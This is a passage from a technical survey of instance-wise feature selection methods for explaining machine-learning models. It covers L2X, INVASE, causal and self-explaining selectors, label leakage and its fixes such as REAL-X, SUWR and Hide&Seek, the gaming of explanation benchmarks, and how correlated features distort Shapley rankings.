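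The baseline network reduces noise in the scores. Suppose a patient's outcome is as unpredictable as a coin toss, even with all the features. The predictor loses at least one bit on average, whatever the selector chooses. The baseline loses a bit too, so subtracting its loss keeps the selector from being penalized for an outcome that no choice of features could have predicted. The subtraction doesn't change which subset is best, because the baseline's loss is the same for all of them. Noise is a known weakness of this kind of training, and Chen and colleagues gave it as a reason for preferring the Gumbel-softmax trick in L2X.

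INVASE also differs from L2X in what it explains. Its predictor learns from the true labels, so Covert and colleagues treat the predictor as the model that INVASE explains. They say the baseline network could be trained separately and mainly reduces variance. Learning from the true labels suits questions about the data, such as which measurements predict a patient's outcome. For example, Yoon (2020), in *End-to-End Machine Learning Frameworks for Medicine*, used the selection probabilities to compare subgroups of patients.

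The penalty weight λ can differ widely between experiments. *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) reports running INVASE with λ between 0.1 and 0.2 on one group of datasets and between 7 and 11 in another experiment.

### The Syn1–Syn6 tasks

Researchers often compare selectors on six synthetic tasks adapted from those of Chen and colleagues. The standard version has 11 features, and Yoon also used a version with 100, in which the extra features are irrelevant. In each task, the label is 1 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(g)), where g is a score calculated from some of the features. The formulas below follow *Toward Causal-Aware RL* (2022).

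| Task | Score g | Relevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | x1·x2 | 1, 2 |
| Syn2 | x3² + x4² + x5² + x6² − 4 | 3 to 6 |
| Syn3 | −10·sin(2·x7) + 2·abs(x8) + x9 + exp(−x10) | 7 to 10 |
| Syn4 | as Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise as Syn2 | 1, 2 and 11, or 3 to 6 and 11 |
| Syn5 | as Syn1 if x11 < 0, otherwise as Syn3 | 1, 2 and 11, or 7 to 10 and 11 |
| Syn6 | as Syn2 if x11 < 0, otherwise as Syn3 | 3 to 6 and 11, or 7 to 10 and 11 |

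*Copula for Instance-wise Feature Selection and Ranking* (2023) points out that the first three tasks have the same relevant features for every instance, so only the last three test whether a method adapts to the instance. In those three, x11 is a switch feature, meaning its value determines which other features are relevant.

Each list gets two scores. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of the relevant features that the list contains, and the *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the share of the list that is irrelevant. A perfect selector has a TPR of 100% and an FDR of 0%. If features 1, 2 and 11 are relevant and the list is 1, 2, 3 and 11, the TPR is 100% and the FDR is 25%.

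These measures penalise selecting a fixed number of features, k, in Syn4 and Syn5, where some instances have three relevant features and others five. If the two kinds of instance are equally common, even a perfect ranking gives an average TPR of 90% and an FDR of 12.5% with k = 4. With k = 5, the TPR is 100% but the FDR rises to 20%. Yoon separated the two kinds when comparing L2X with INVASE, to test whether INVASE adjusted the number of features it selected. The INVASE paper's abstract reports that the method significantly outperformed its competitors on synthetic and real data. Later tests of leakage make its scores on these tasks harder to interpret.

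The tasks also count a feature as relevant if it appears in the formula, even for instances where it makes no difference. In Syn1, when x1 is 0, the product x1x2 is 0 whatever x2 is, so the label is 1 with probability 1/2. Knowing x1 alone gives that probability, which makes {x1} a perfect subset by the mutual-information criterion, but its TPR is only 50%. Values very close to 0 are rare, so this affects few instances strongly, but a selector with perfect scores on Syn1 would sometimes report a feature that the prediction doesn't need.

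### Information is not influence

L2X and INVASE both select features that carry information about the answer. In *Instance-wise Causal Feature Selection for Model Interpretation*, Panda, Kancheti and Balasubramanian (2021) object that mutual information does not always capture causal strength, and argue that an explanation should name the inputs that cause the model's output. The earlier model f(x1, x2) = x1, with x2 a copy of x1, supports their objection because both features carry the same information about the output, but only x1 influences it.

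Panda and colleagues treat the model as a causal graph with an arrow from each input to the output. To measure the strength of some of the arrows, one cuts them, feeds the output random values in their place, and calculates how far the joint distribution changes. If the inputs are independent, this measure equals

I(X_S; Y | X_R) = H(Y | X_R) − H(Y | X),

where R is the set of features outside S. The last term doesn't depend on S. The method therefore looks for the k features whose removal leaves the answer most uncertain, so it is closer to a search for a necessary subset than a sufficient one. In an XOR of two independent features, one feature alone carries no information about the output, but it has a strength of one full bit because the output becomes a coin toss without it.

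The formula can give misleading strengths when features are not independent. If x2 is a copy of x1, the formula gives x1 a strength of zero even when x1 is the only cause of the output, because the output can still be predicted from x2 after x1 is removed. For images, Panda and colleagues assume that each pixel depends only on others in the same small patch, which makes the patches independent. Real images violate this assumption, since an edge or an area of sky usually continues into the next patch.

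The implementation partly avoids the problem. It sets the selected patches to zero and runs the original model on the rest, instead of training a predictor. In the copy example, setting x1 to zero changes the output at (1, 1) but setting x2 to zero does not, so the method would correctly credit x1. Setting patches to zero intervenes on the model's inputs, whereas the formula with real conditional probabilities does not.

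Using the model this way can make the removed patches look more important than they are. The method rewards any removal that lowers the probability of the original answer, even if the probability falls only because the model makes errors on partly blank images. A selector could therefore learn to blank out patches in patterns that cause such errors. In L2X, by contrast, a predictor's errors can only make the selected features look less informative.

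Panda and colleagues compared their method with L2X on pairs of image classes, using post-hoc accuracy. They used patches of 4 by 4 pixels and averaged the results over five runs.

| Images | Kept | Causal method | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 patches | 95.3% | 94.2% |
| T-shirts and shoes | 4 patches | 91.0% | 88.5% |
| T-shirts and shoes | 6 patches | 95.6% | 96.3% |
| Birds and trucks | 20% of pixels | 60% | 51% |
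| Birds and trucks | 40% of pixels | 78% | 66% |

The differences on the first two pairs of classes are small, and Chen and colleagues had reported 95.8% for L2X on the same digits with four patches. The causal method did clearly better on birds and trucks, but guessing between two classes would be right about half the time, so the 20% of pixels that each method chose preserved little of the decision.

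The researchers also measured a "causal effect", defined as the probability of the class with the selected patches visible minus its probability with the same number of randomly chosen patches visible. For digits with four patches, this was 0.351 for their method and 0.318 for L2X. The measure usefully compares a selection with a random one, but it still tests how well the visible patches support the answer. Removing the selected patches and measuring how much the probability fell would have tested the method's causal claim more directly. Both measures also replace patches with zeros and run the original model, as the causal method does in training, whereas L2X trains with a separate predictor.

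### A classifier that outputs its own reasons

Bassan and colleagues put the classifier and the selector in one network. Their method, *sufficient subset training*, gives the network two outputs that share the same hidden layers. One is the usual set of class scores. The other gives each feature a number between 0 and 1, and the features that reach 0.5 form the subset S.

Each training step runs the network twice. The first pass takes the complete instance and returns a class and a subset. The method then builds a masked input, which keeps the features in S and replaces the others, and the second pass classifies it. Training minimises

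prediction loss + λ · faithfulness loss + ξ · size loss.

The prediction loss compares the first answer with the true label. The faithfulness loss compares the answer on the masked input with the class from the first pass, so it is small when S is enough to preserve that class. The size loss adds up the feature numbers from the second output, which pushes them towards zero and makes S smaller. Without it, the network could keep the faithfulness loss small by selecting every feature.

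The replacement values determine what kind of sufficiency the network learns. They can come from a fixed baseline, random sampling or an *adversarial attack*, an optimisation that looks for small changes to the other features that would alter the class. Bassan and colleagues used such attacks for their main image tests and compared the results with those of anchors and backward selection on ordinarily trained networks. The table gives the average subset size as a share of the image, and how often the subset preserved the prediction under attack.

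| Images | Size, trained subset | Held | Size, backward selection | Held | Change in accuracy from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | 2.4% | 98.1% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | 0.9% | 84.6% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.5% | 80.9% | 0.15% | 77.3% | −4.7% |

The trained network returned its subset in a fraction of a millisecond, while backward selection took more than four minutes on average per ImageNet image. Anchors held more often on ImageNet, at 88.9%, but they covered 20% of the image. Training takes about twice as much computation as usual because of the second pass, and more when each step includes an attack.

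The average subset is 1.4% of a digit image, or about 11 pixels. A failed attack doesn't prove that a subset is sufficient, since a stronger attack might succeed. The attacks also change each pixel by at most 0.12, and a network trained to resist such changes may keep its answer even when no pixels are held fixed. The 99.3% would therefore be more informative if reported with the same figure for an empty subset.

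Subset size depended heavily on what replaced the other features. On MNIST, random replacement gave subsets of 0.65% of the pixels, or about five, and accuracy rose by 0.36%. Setting the other pixels to zero gave subsets of 23.7%, and accuracy fell by 1.26%. Five pixels are too few for a person to recognize the digit, but they can be enough for this network because its training rewarded it for keeping the same answer when the other pixels were replaced.

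Subset size also depends on the threshold. When Bassan and colleagues reduced ξ towards zero, the subsets grew to half the image and stopped. They attribute this to the random starting values, about half of which lie above 0.5 and then barely change. For text, random replacement produced subsets of 50% of a film review and 54% of the input in a second task, which suggests that the size loss had little effect there. The researchers instead attribute the long subsets to training for faithfulness and size together. Half a review is not a short explanation, although accuracy fell by less than 1% on both text tasks.

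### When the network explains itself

Training a model to choose the features that explain its predictions also teaches it to classify partly hidden inputs, which makes its behaviour on them easier to interpret. But it complicates the comparison with backward selection and anchors, which were applied to ordinary networks. The higher scores of the subsets chosen by the trained model may come as much from a steadier model as from a better choice of features.

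The selected subsets do not always preserve the prediction. In *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of network to predict the next step in a business process, using one log from an IT help desk, one of IT incidents and two from a bank. When they replaced the unselected features at random, the predicted step stayed the same for 41% to 67% of instances, depending on the log. Restricting the search to very small penalties on subset size raised this to between 61% and 81%. Anchors did much worse, partly because the algorithm often reached its ten-minute time limit.

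On the help-desk log, the share of subsets that held rose from 41% to 74%, but the average subset grew from 16 to 23 feature values and accuracy fell from 79.9% to 73.0%. That was still above the ordinary network's 66.9%. On one of the banking logs, accuracy was 71.8% and 71.4% under the two settings, below the ordinary network's 75.5%.

For an audit, the main limitation of a self-explaining network is that it explains a new model. If a bank's existing classifier refused an applicant, training a self-explaining replacement doesn't reveal why. L2X can be applied to the existing classifier without changing it, although its selector may describe that classifier badly. Training a self-explaining network can make the model and the explanation agree by changing the model.

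Even when one network both predicts the class and selects the features, features outside the subset may have had a large influence on the prediction. In sufficient subset training, the class comes from the first pass, which uses the whole input and also outputs the subset. INVASE's predictor never receives the values of the unselected features, so if its answer is used as the prediction, those features can affect it only through the selector's choice. A self-explaining classifier could do the same by using the class from the second pass as its final answer, but it would lose whatever accuracy the hidden features had provided.

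## When the choice of features gives away the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, trained L2X to select a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit. The predictor received only that pixel but classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for an ordinary network given all 784 pixels. The colour of one pixel isn't enough to identify a digit that accurately. The selector, which receives the whole image, had learned to recognise the digit and encode its prediction in the pixel's position. For example, one position might stand for a 3 and another for an 8, whatever the pixel's colour.

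In *leakage*, the selector's choice of features carries information about the label or the hidden features, separately from the values of the chosen features. L2X and INVASE are prone to leakage because they train the selector and predictor together. If the selector favours a certain pixel for 3s, the predictor learns to predict a 3 when that pixel is selected, which rewards the selector for choosing it again. The reader then sees one grey pixel and learns nothing about why the image is a 3.

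Jethani and colleagues prove that such codes can be the best solution to the training problem. Suppose the features fully determine the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and every selected feature carries a penalty. The highest-scoring pair of networks then selects at most one feature per instance. With p features, there are p + 1 ways to select at most one, which is enough to give every class its own selection pattern. The predictor can then always be right, so selecting a second feature would only add to the penalty.

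If the label is uncertain, each pattern can stand for a set of class probabilities instead of a class. An image of 784 pixels has 307,721 patterns of at most two pixels, so the selector can encode probabilities quite finely, and the predictor doesn't need to use any pixel's value.

### The missing switch feature

Leakage can also remove an important feature from an otherwise sensible list. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting mortality among patients with chest pain. An abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, might make heart imaging the best guide to the risk, while a normal level might make a chest X-ray more useful. Troponin is then a switch feature. If the selector lists imaging results for some patients and X-ray results for others, the predictor can infer the troponin result from which one is listed. Listing troponin as well would increase the penalty without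 improving the prediction, so the best strategy leaves it out for every patient.

That proof requires each branch to use a different set of features. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) proves a more general result for any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. Suppose a café sells ice cream only when the temperature is at least 25°C. The selector can show the temperature on warm days and hide it on cold ones. The predictor can then treat a blank as "cold" and be just as accurate. The networks can hide any one of the ranges this way, so they can hide the feature at least as often as its most common range occurs.

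In the Syn4–Syn6 tasks, the switch feature x11, which determines which other features matter, is negative half the time, so the networks can leave it out for half the instances without losing accuracy. In Ellinson and colleagues' tests, INVASE listed x11 for about 51% of instances and L2X for about 58%. INVASE's true positive rates on the three tasks were 90%, 83% and 90%, and correcting this error would have raised them all to at least 99.8%. A rate of 90% therefore overstates the quality of INVASE's explanations, because about half of them omit x11.

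### What counts as leakage

Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand give a small example in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning*. Two independent features are each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the label is their sum.

| x1 | x2 | Label | What the selector shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | x1 = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | x2 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | x2 = 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | nothing |

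The selector shows three of the eight feature values and hides the other five (62.5%). Yet each row shows something different, so a predictor that has learned which row each display stands for gets every label right and could also reconstruct both features. Someone who saw only x1 = 1, and didn't know how the selector had chosen it, would consider labels 1 and 2 equally likely.

Oosterhuis and colleagues define leakage by comparing these two states of knowledge. A selector has no *label leakage* if knowing that it chose S doesn't change the probabilities of the label:

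p(y | x_S) = p(y | x_S, the selector chose S).

It has no *feature leakage* if the same is true of the hidden features R:

p(x_R | x_S) = p(x_R | x_S, the selector chose S).

In the top row of the table, the probability that the label is 2 is 1/2 on the left of the first equation and 1 on the right.

They prove that a selector avoids both kinds of leakage exactly when the probability of choosing S depends only on the values in S. Changing a hidden value or the label must not change that probability. The selector in the table breaks this rule because, when x1 is 1, it shows x1 if x2 is also 1 but x2 if x2 is 0.

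The condition is very strict. Suppose a selector must show exactly one of two independent features, x1 and x2. The probability of showing x1 can depend only on the value of x1, and the probability of showing x2 only on the value of x2. The two probabilities must add up to 1 for every combination of values, so both must be constant, and the selector has to treat every instance the same way. Oosterhuis and colleagues show that this holds for any number of features, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

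The condition also excludes some harmless explanations. The earlier model outputs 1 only if three independent features are all 1. For the instance (1, 0, 1), the smallest sufficient subset is x2, because x2 = 0 determines the output. But if the search checks x1 before x2, selecting only x2 reveals that x1 is 1. This is feature leakage, but it adds no information about the output, which x2 = 0 already determines. A subset that passes a sufficiency test on the original model is sufficient regardless of how it was found. Leakage is harmful when a predictor, or a test of the explanation, treats information encoded in the choice of features as evidence in the features themselves.

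### Training the predictor on random subsets

One fix is to keep the predictor from learning patterns in the selector's choices. In REAL-X, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, the predictor trains on random subsets that include each feature with probability 1/2, regardless of the instance. As with the networks that approximate conditional removal, the best possible predictor then outputs p(y | x_S). The selector learns to choose features that work well with this predictor, with a penalty for each feature chosen, as in INVASE. The predictor can train before the selector or alongside it, as long as it never learns from the selector's choices.

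The researchers also trained a separate network, EVAL-X, on random subsets of features to test other selectors. It predicts the label from the features a selector picks. The table shows the results for handwritten digits.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X, trained jointly | 92.8% | 56.9% |
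| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Predictions from the pixels L2X selected were hardly better than guessing. REAL-X did well partly because the network that scored its selections had the same kind of training as the one that guided them. Chest X-rays provided more independent evidence. Two radiologists looked at the selections for 50 images and ranked the four methods by whether they showed enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had the best average rank, 1.08, followed by its jointly trained version at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. Since the two versions of REAL-X used the same optimisation and penalty, the gap suggests that joint training made the selections worse. The ranking doesn't measure how accurately a doctor could diagnose patients from the selected parts.

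The main drawback is that the predictor must handle every possible subset but is trained on almost no short ones. With 100 features, the random subsets contain 50 on average, and one with five or fewer practically never occurs. Ellinson and colleagues suggest that this is why REAL-X predicts less accurately from short subsets. REAL-X can also select more features than it needs. In Jethani and colleagues' version of Syn4, 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

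The sources disagree about whether REAL-X leaks. Ellinson and colleagues list it as free from leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found otherwise in a test with ten features, each 0 or 1, and the label

y = (x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x5·x6 + x7·x8 + x9·x10)².

There are only 1,024 possible inputs, so linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, could closely approximate the lowest error possible without leakage for each average number of selected features. L2X, INVASE, REAL-X and TabNet (a single network that both selects features and predicts the label) all had errors below this minimum. TabNet predicted every label perfectly from two features, although the label depends on ten.

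The disagreement comes largely from two meanings of the word. REAL-X stops the predictor from decoding the selector's choices, but the selector still uses the whole instance to make them. In the two-feature sum example, suppose the predictor outputs the average label given the values it receives. The selector can show nothing for (1, 0) and (0, 1), because the overall average of 1 is correct, and show both features for (1, 1) and (0, 0). This strategy hides half of all the values and makes no errors. Any selector that meets the strict condition and hides half has a mean squared error of 0.25. The predictor has decoded nothing, but an informed reader can still infer from the empty list that the two features differ.

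### Revealing one feature at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a method that meets their condition, called *sequential unmasking without reversion* (SUWR). It builds the list as follows.

1. It starts with every feature hidden.
2. A network receives the values revealed so far and decides whether to stop.
3. If it continues, the network uses the same values to choose what to reveal next. A revealed feature stays on the list.
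4. When the process stops, or reaches a set maximum number of steps, the predictor gives its answer from the revealed values.

A hidden value can't influence the list, because no decision uses it. The order in which features appear can also help a reader follow how each new value changed the prediction. On small pictures of clothing, SUWR revealed one nine-pixel patch at a time. It correctly classified one pair of trousers from two patches and a bag from four, three on the bag's edges and one empty.

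This guarantee makes some lists longer. SUWR must choose the first feature before seeing any feature values, so the probabilities of that choice are the same for every instance. In the model that outputs 1 only if all three features are 1, it might always reveal x1, x2 and x3 in that order, stopping at the first 0. Its lists would contain 1.75 features on average, while the smallest sufficient subsets contain 1.25. For (1, 1, 0), it would list all three features even though x3 = 0 alone determines the output. A SUWR list is therefore a complete record of what the predictor used, but it may not be a minimal subset. Each step also requires another run of the selecting network, which is slow when there are many features. Revealing patches instead of single pixels was a way to reduce the number of runs.

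On Syn4–Syn6, SUWR always selected the switch feature and found 97% to 100% of the relevant features. In Syn4, 20% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 42% for REAL-X and 10% for INVASE, but INVASE missed the switch feature in 44% of instances. SUWR's predictions also separated the two labels best on new data in all three tasks. Oosterhuis and colleagues think this is because leakage offers more ways to overfit, as when a code matches the training labels closely but fails on other instances.

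### Replacing hidden values with random ones

The codes in the ice-cream example and in Syn4–Syn6 work because a blank is easy to recognise. Hide&Seek, the method that Ellinson and colleagues propose, fills the gaps with values from other instances. Its selector gives each feature a mask m_i between 0 and 1, and the predictor receives

z_i = m_i·x_i + (1 − m_i)·r_i,

where r_i is the value of the same feature in a random row of the training data. A mask of 1 leaves the real value intact, a mask of 0 replaces it completely, and a mask of 0.7 mixes 70% of the real value with 30% of the random one. A feature counts as selected if its mask is above 0.5. As in L2X, the smooth masks allow training by ordinary gradient descent.

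Suppose the selector hides x11 whenever it is negative. If hidden values were left blank, whether x11 was blank would always reveal its sign. But when hidden values are replaced with random ones, the predictor receives a positive value half of the times x11 is hidden. That value is indistinguishable from a real one, so the predictor often uses the wrong features. This makes the predictions worse, so the selector learns to show x11.

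Hide&Seek also raises the price of features gradually. After t of T rounds of training, the price is

λ_t = (t/T)²·λ_max,

so the networks first learn to predict and only later come under pressure to shorten the list. The rate of increase matters a lot. The F1 score, which combines the true positive rate with the share of selected features that are relevant, averaged 97% over the six tasks with this schedule but only 83% when the price rose in a straight line.

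The table compares the selector-based methods on the standard tasks with 11 independent features. Each pair of numbers gives the median true positive rate and median false discovery rate over 20 runs.

| Task | Hide&Seek | REAL-X | INVASE | L2X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syn1 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 9% | 100% / 0% | 30% / 70% |
| Syn2 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 0% | 75% / 25% |
| Syn3 | 99% / 0% | 82% / 1% | 91% / 0% | 43% / 57% |
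| Syn4 | 99% / 4% | 98% / 15% | 90% / 4% | 44% / 65% |
| Syn5 | 97% / 3% | 88% / 9% | 83% / 1% | 53% / 57% |
| Syn6 | 98% / 4% | 91% / 4% | 90% / 9% | 53% / 47% |
| Switch feature listed | 100% | 100% | about 51% | about 58% |
| Typical run time | 5 seconds | 76 seconds | 79 minutes | 3 seconds |

The run times reflect differences in network size and training length as well as in method. Hide&Seek's networks had about 3,000 adjustable parameters, REAL-X's about 57,000 and INVASE's about 100,000, and INVASE trained for 10,000 passes through the data while Hide&Seek trained for 500. A shortage of data limited L2X's performance, as did its fixed list length in Syn4 and Syn5. When Ellinson and colleagues trained the methods on a million instances instead of 10,000, L2X's true positive rate on Syn4–Syn6 rose to between 83% and 91%. INVASE's stayed at 90%, 84% and 90%, as one would expect if leakage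 was limiting it.

Adding 89 irrelevant features removed most of Hide&Seek's lead. Its F1 scores on Syn4–Syn6 fell to 66%, 77% and 70%, while REAL-X scored 68% on all three and INVASE scored 53%, 63% and 84%. Averaging the masks of ten Hide&Seek models raised its scores to 73%, 79% and 75%.

Comparisons between papers are less reliable still. Ellinson and colleagues noticed that the published formula for Syn3 differs from the code that came with it, which uses

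g = −10·sin(0.2·x7) + abs(x8) + x9 + exp(−x10) − 2.4.

They followed the code, whereas Oosterhuis and colleagues give the published formula. Syn5 and Syn6 contain Syn3, so scores on all three tasks may be for different problems, depending on which version was used.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible if every mask is exactly 0 or 1 and the replacement values come from conditional removal, because the predictor's input then has the same distribution as real data. Hide&Seek itself uses intermediate masks and marginal removal. Marginal and conditional removal are the same when features are independent, but even then the intermediate masks can leak information. For a feature that is always 0 or 1, a mask of 0.5 can produce a value of 0.5, which never occurs in real data.

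The argument also treats the subset as fixed, but the selector chooses it based on the instance. Suppose a feature is 0 or 1 with equal chance, independently of the others, and the selector hides it only when it is 1. The predictor then receives a 1 only a quarter of the time, and whenever it does, the real value was 1. The input has the same distribution as real data if the selector meets Oosterhuis and colleagues' condition, but nothing in Hide&Seek enforces that condition. The evidence that Hide&Seek avoids leakage is therefore experimental, and the main test would detect leakage only when the selector hides the switch feature.

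### Explaining a class the user has named

Leakage can occur without a trained selector. Many scoring methods, including LIME and SHAP, explain one class at a time by scoring how strongly each feature supports it. A list of the highest-scoring features leaves out the evidence against the class. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, describe a model that estimates a patient's risk of returning to hospital from a discharge summary. The summary says the patient "denies chest pain", and the estimated risk is 55%. If the explanation omits "denies" because it lowers the risk, the reader sees "chest pain", and the risk appears to be 80%.

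Researchers who test explanations often ask for an explanation of the true label, which lets the label influence the choice of features. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath prove that the chosen features can then predict the label better than all the features together. They tested seven methods that choose features this way on heart recordings, photographs of the retina and discharge summaries. With many of the methods, a network gave the true label a higher probability when it received only the top-scoring features than when it received all of them. Estimation error could explain some of this gap, but the gap was much smaller or absent with methods that don't depend on a class.

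In ordinary use nobody knows the true label, so people explain the class that the model predicts. This prediction depends only on the input, so the listed features cannot be more informative than the complete input on average, but they can still make the predicted class look too likely for a particular instance. If a model gives a patient a 52% risk of death and highlights only the notes that support this prediction, a busy doctor could miss most of the evidence that the patient will survive.

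Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath instead propose scoring features by how close they bring the prediction to the probabilities that the full input gives for all classes, measured by KL divergence. They call such methods *distribution-aware*. One of them, SHAP-KL, calculates Shapley values for this measure. If the full input gives a risk of 55%, a subset that gives 80% scores slightly worse than one that gives 30%, so exaggerating the risk has no advantage.

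When the other methods explained the predicted class, distribution-aware methods scored best on the heart recordings and retinal photographs, though their margin on the heart recordings was negligible. LIME and a variant of SHAP scored best on the discharge summaries. Explaining one class is also the right choice for some questions. For example, a chemist who wants to know which parts of various molecules make them likely to stop a bacterium from growing can explain the "stops growth" class for every molecule.

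Much of the problem with "denies" comes from showing only the highest scores. A list sorted by absolute score, such as SHAP's waterfall plot, would show the word with a minus sign if its effect were large enough.

### Tests that a leak can pass

Post-hoc accuracy doesn't reward leaks that a selector's own predictor has learned to use. But it runs the original model on mostly blank inputs, which that model wasn't trained on.

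Hooker and colleagues tried to solve this in 2019 with *remove and retrain* (ROAR). ROAR removes the features that an explanation method ranks highest from the training and test data, trains a new model on what remains, and measures how far the accuracy falls. A related test keeps only the highest-ranked features and looks for high accuracy. Both tests avoid the unfamiliar inputs, but they let the new model learn the code. A network trained on L2X's one-pixel images could learn which position stands for which digit, and the pixels would then score very highly on the second test. In the first test, a code in the positions of the removed features could keep accuracy high and make important features look useless.

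EVAL-X prevents this by training on random subsets, and one network can test every method. Jethani and colleagues checked its accuracy on the tasks with 11 features by training a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible subsets. EVAL-X gave slightly lower scores than the separate models but ranked the selectors in almost the same order. This check is impossible for images with hundreds of pixels. On those images, EVAL-X also has the same weakness as REAL-X, because small subsets rarely appear in its training.

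Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, report that selectors can also beat EVAL-X, and that two simple ways of encoding the label achieve optimal scores. They illustrate encoding with a selector that shows a full stop when the prediction is positive and a comma when it is negative. Whether this would fool EVAL-X depends on the data. Suppose a review is 51% likely to be positive when a full stop is visible, and 49% likely when a comma is visible. EVAL-X would then predict the same label as the selector every time, and its accuracy would equal that of the selector's hidden classification, because accuracy gives full credit for a correct guess even at 51% confidence. Scoring the probability that EVAL-X gives to the label, as Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath do in their own tests, would show that the punctuation contains almost no information.

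Hsia and colleagues also attacked ERASER, a benchmark for explanations of text, without changing the explanations. ERASER has two scores based on the model's confidence in its predicted label. *Sufficiency*, in the form they use, is the confidence on the listed words alone minus the confidence on the whole text. *Comprehensiveness* is the confidence on the whole text minus the confidence on the text without the listed words, so it roughly tests whether those words are necessary. The two scores add up to at most 1.

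The attack adds a second network that detects whether the input is a complete text, a list of explanatory words, or a text without those words. For a complete text, the system returns the original model's prediction. It assigns 100% confidence to the label that the explanatory words were chosen to explain, and 0% to that label when given only the remaining text. On a set of film reviews, this raised the average comprehensiveness of four explanation methods by 0.59 and their average sufficiency by 0.05. Sufficiency had less room to rise because the original model was already 86% confident on the explanatory words.

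One of the four methods highlighted words at random. Its two scores on the film reviews came to 0.77 with the detector added, while LIME's came to 0.37 without it. Adding the detector left the predictions and highlighted words for complete reviews essentially unchanged. Such scores can still help compare explanations of one fixed model that nobody has tuned for the test. They are poor evidence when a developer submits both the model and its explanations, because the developer can raise them by changing how the model responds to incomplete texts.

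## What correlated features do to a short explanation

Leakage can remove an important feature from a short list because the selector encodes its value some other way. Correlated features can cause similar omissions even without a trained selector. Many datasets record nearly the same fact several times, for example as a customer's bills in consecutive months or as the perimeter and area of a tumour cell. A short list may then include the same fact twice or omit it.

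### Two kinds of redundancy

*Conditional mutual information* measures how much a feature X_j reduces uncertainty about the output Y for someone who already knows a set of features Z:

I(X_j; Y | Z) = H(Y | Z) − H(Y | Z, X_j).

Masoomi, Wu and colleagues, in *Instance-wise Feature Grouping*, use this measure to define two kinds of redundancy. A feature is redundant *about the output*, given Z, if

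I(X_j; Y) ≠ 0 but I(X_j; Y | Z) = 0.

Such a feature carries information about the output by itself but adds nothing once Z is known. A feature is redundant *with other features* if Z already determines its value. Masoomi and colleagues write this as I(X_j; X | Z) = 0, where X is the set of all features, including X_j.

A temperature recorded in both Celsius and Fahrenheit is redundant in both senses. Suppose instead that a model only checks whether a customer is over 18, and the data contain both the exact age and an "adult" flag. Given the flag, exact age is redundant about the output, even though the flag doesn't determine the age. But if Z determines a feature's value, that feature can't add anything about the output. Correlation is weaker than either kind of redundancy, since two correlated features can each contain information that the other lacks.

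Redundancy about the output matters most for a short list, and it always depends on Z, the features already known. If two features are copies, each is redundant given the other, so a list can omit either one but not both. Redundancy can also depend on the instance. For example, in the model that outputs 1 only if three features are all 1, x1 is not redundant in general. But for the instance (1, 0, 1), x1 adds nothing once the reader knows that x2 is 0.

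The condition I(X_j; Y) ≠ 0 keeps irrelevant features from counting as redundant, but it also excludes features that matter only in combination. If the data for an XOR model contain a copy of x1, either x1 or its copy is unnecessary, but neither counts as redundant about the output because neither carries any information about it alone.

### Crowding and dilution

Ranking features by Shapley value can fail in two opposite ways when some features are copies of others. In both examples below, removal is conditional, each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every feature of the instance being explained is 1.

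In *crowding*, copies take up places that other features should have. Take the model

f = 2·x1 + 2·x2 + 1.5·x3,

where x2 is a copy of x1. The output is 5.5 and the average output is 2.75. Learning either copy raises the expected output by 2, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each copy comes before the other in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Feature x3 adds 0.75 in every order. The top two are therefore x1 and x2, which together give an output of 4.75. Features x1 and x3 would have given the full 5.5.

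In *dilution*, copies share the credit for a strong signal until none of them makes the list. Take the model

f = 0.4·(x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5) + 1.5·x6 + 0.5·x7,

where x1 to x5 are copies of each other and the other two features are independent. The output is 4 and the average output is 2. Learning one copy raises the expected output by 1, more than any other feature does. But each copy comes first among the five in only a fifth of the orders, so it scores 0.2, while x6 scores 0.75 and x7 scores 0.25. The top two, x6 and x7, give an output of 3.0. One copy and x6 would have given 3.75.

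The number of copies determines which failure occurs. If m copies have a combined weight of w, each scores w/(2m). In the crowding example, w is 4, so two copies score 1 each and both rank above x3. Three copies with the same combined weight would score 0.67 each, so the top two would be x3 and one copy, which is the best pair. Adding one more copy of the same feature can therefore make a top-two list better or worse.

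Marginal removal gives the same scores in both examples but changes the assessment of the lists. In the crowding example, x1 and x2 are now the best pair, with an output of 4.75 compared with 4.5 for x1 and x3. In the dilution example, x6 and x7 give 3.0, while one copy and x6 give 2.95. Neither list is a mistake for someone who wants to know which inputs affect the model's output when changed separately. But someone who reads only "x6 and x7" still wouldn't learn that the other five inputs record a single fact, or that this fact affects the output more than x6 does.

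### What each method does with copies

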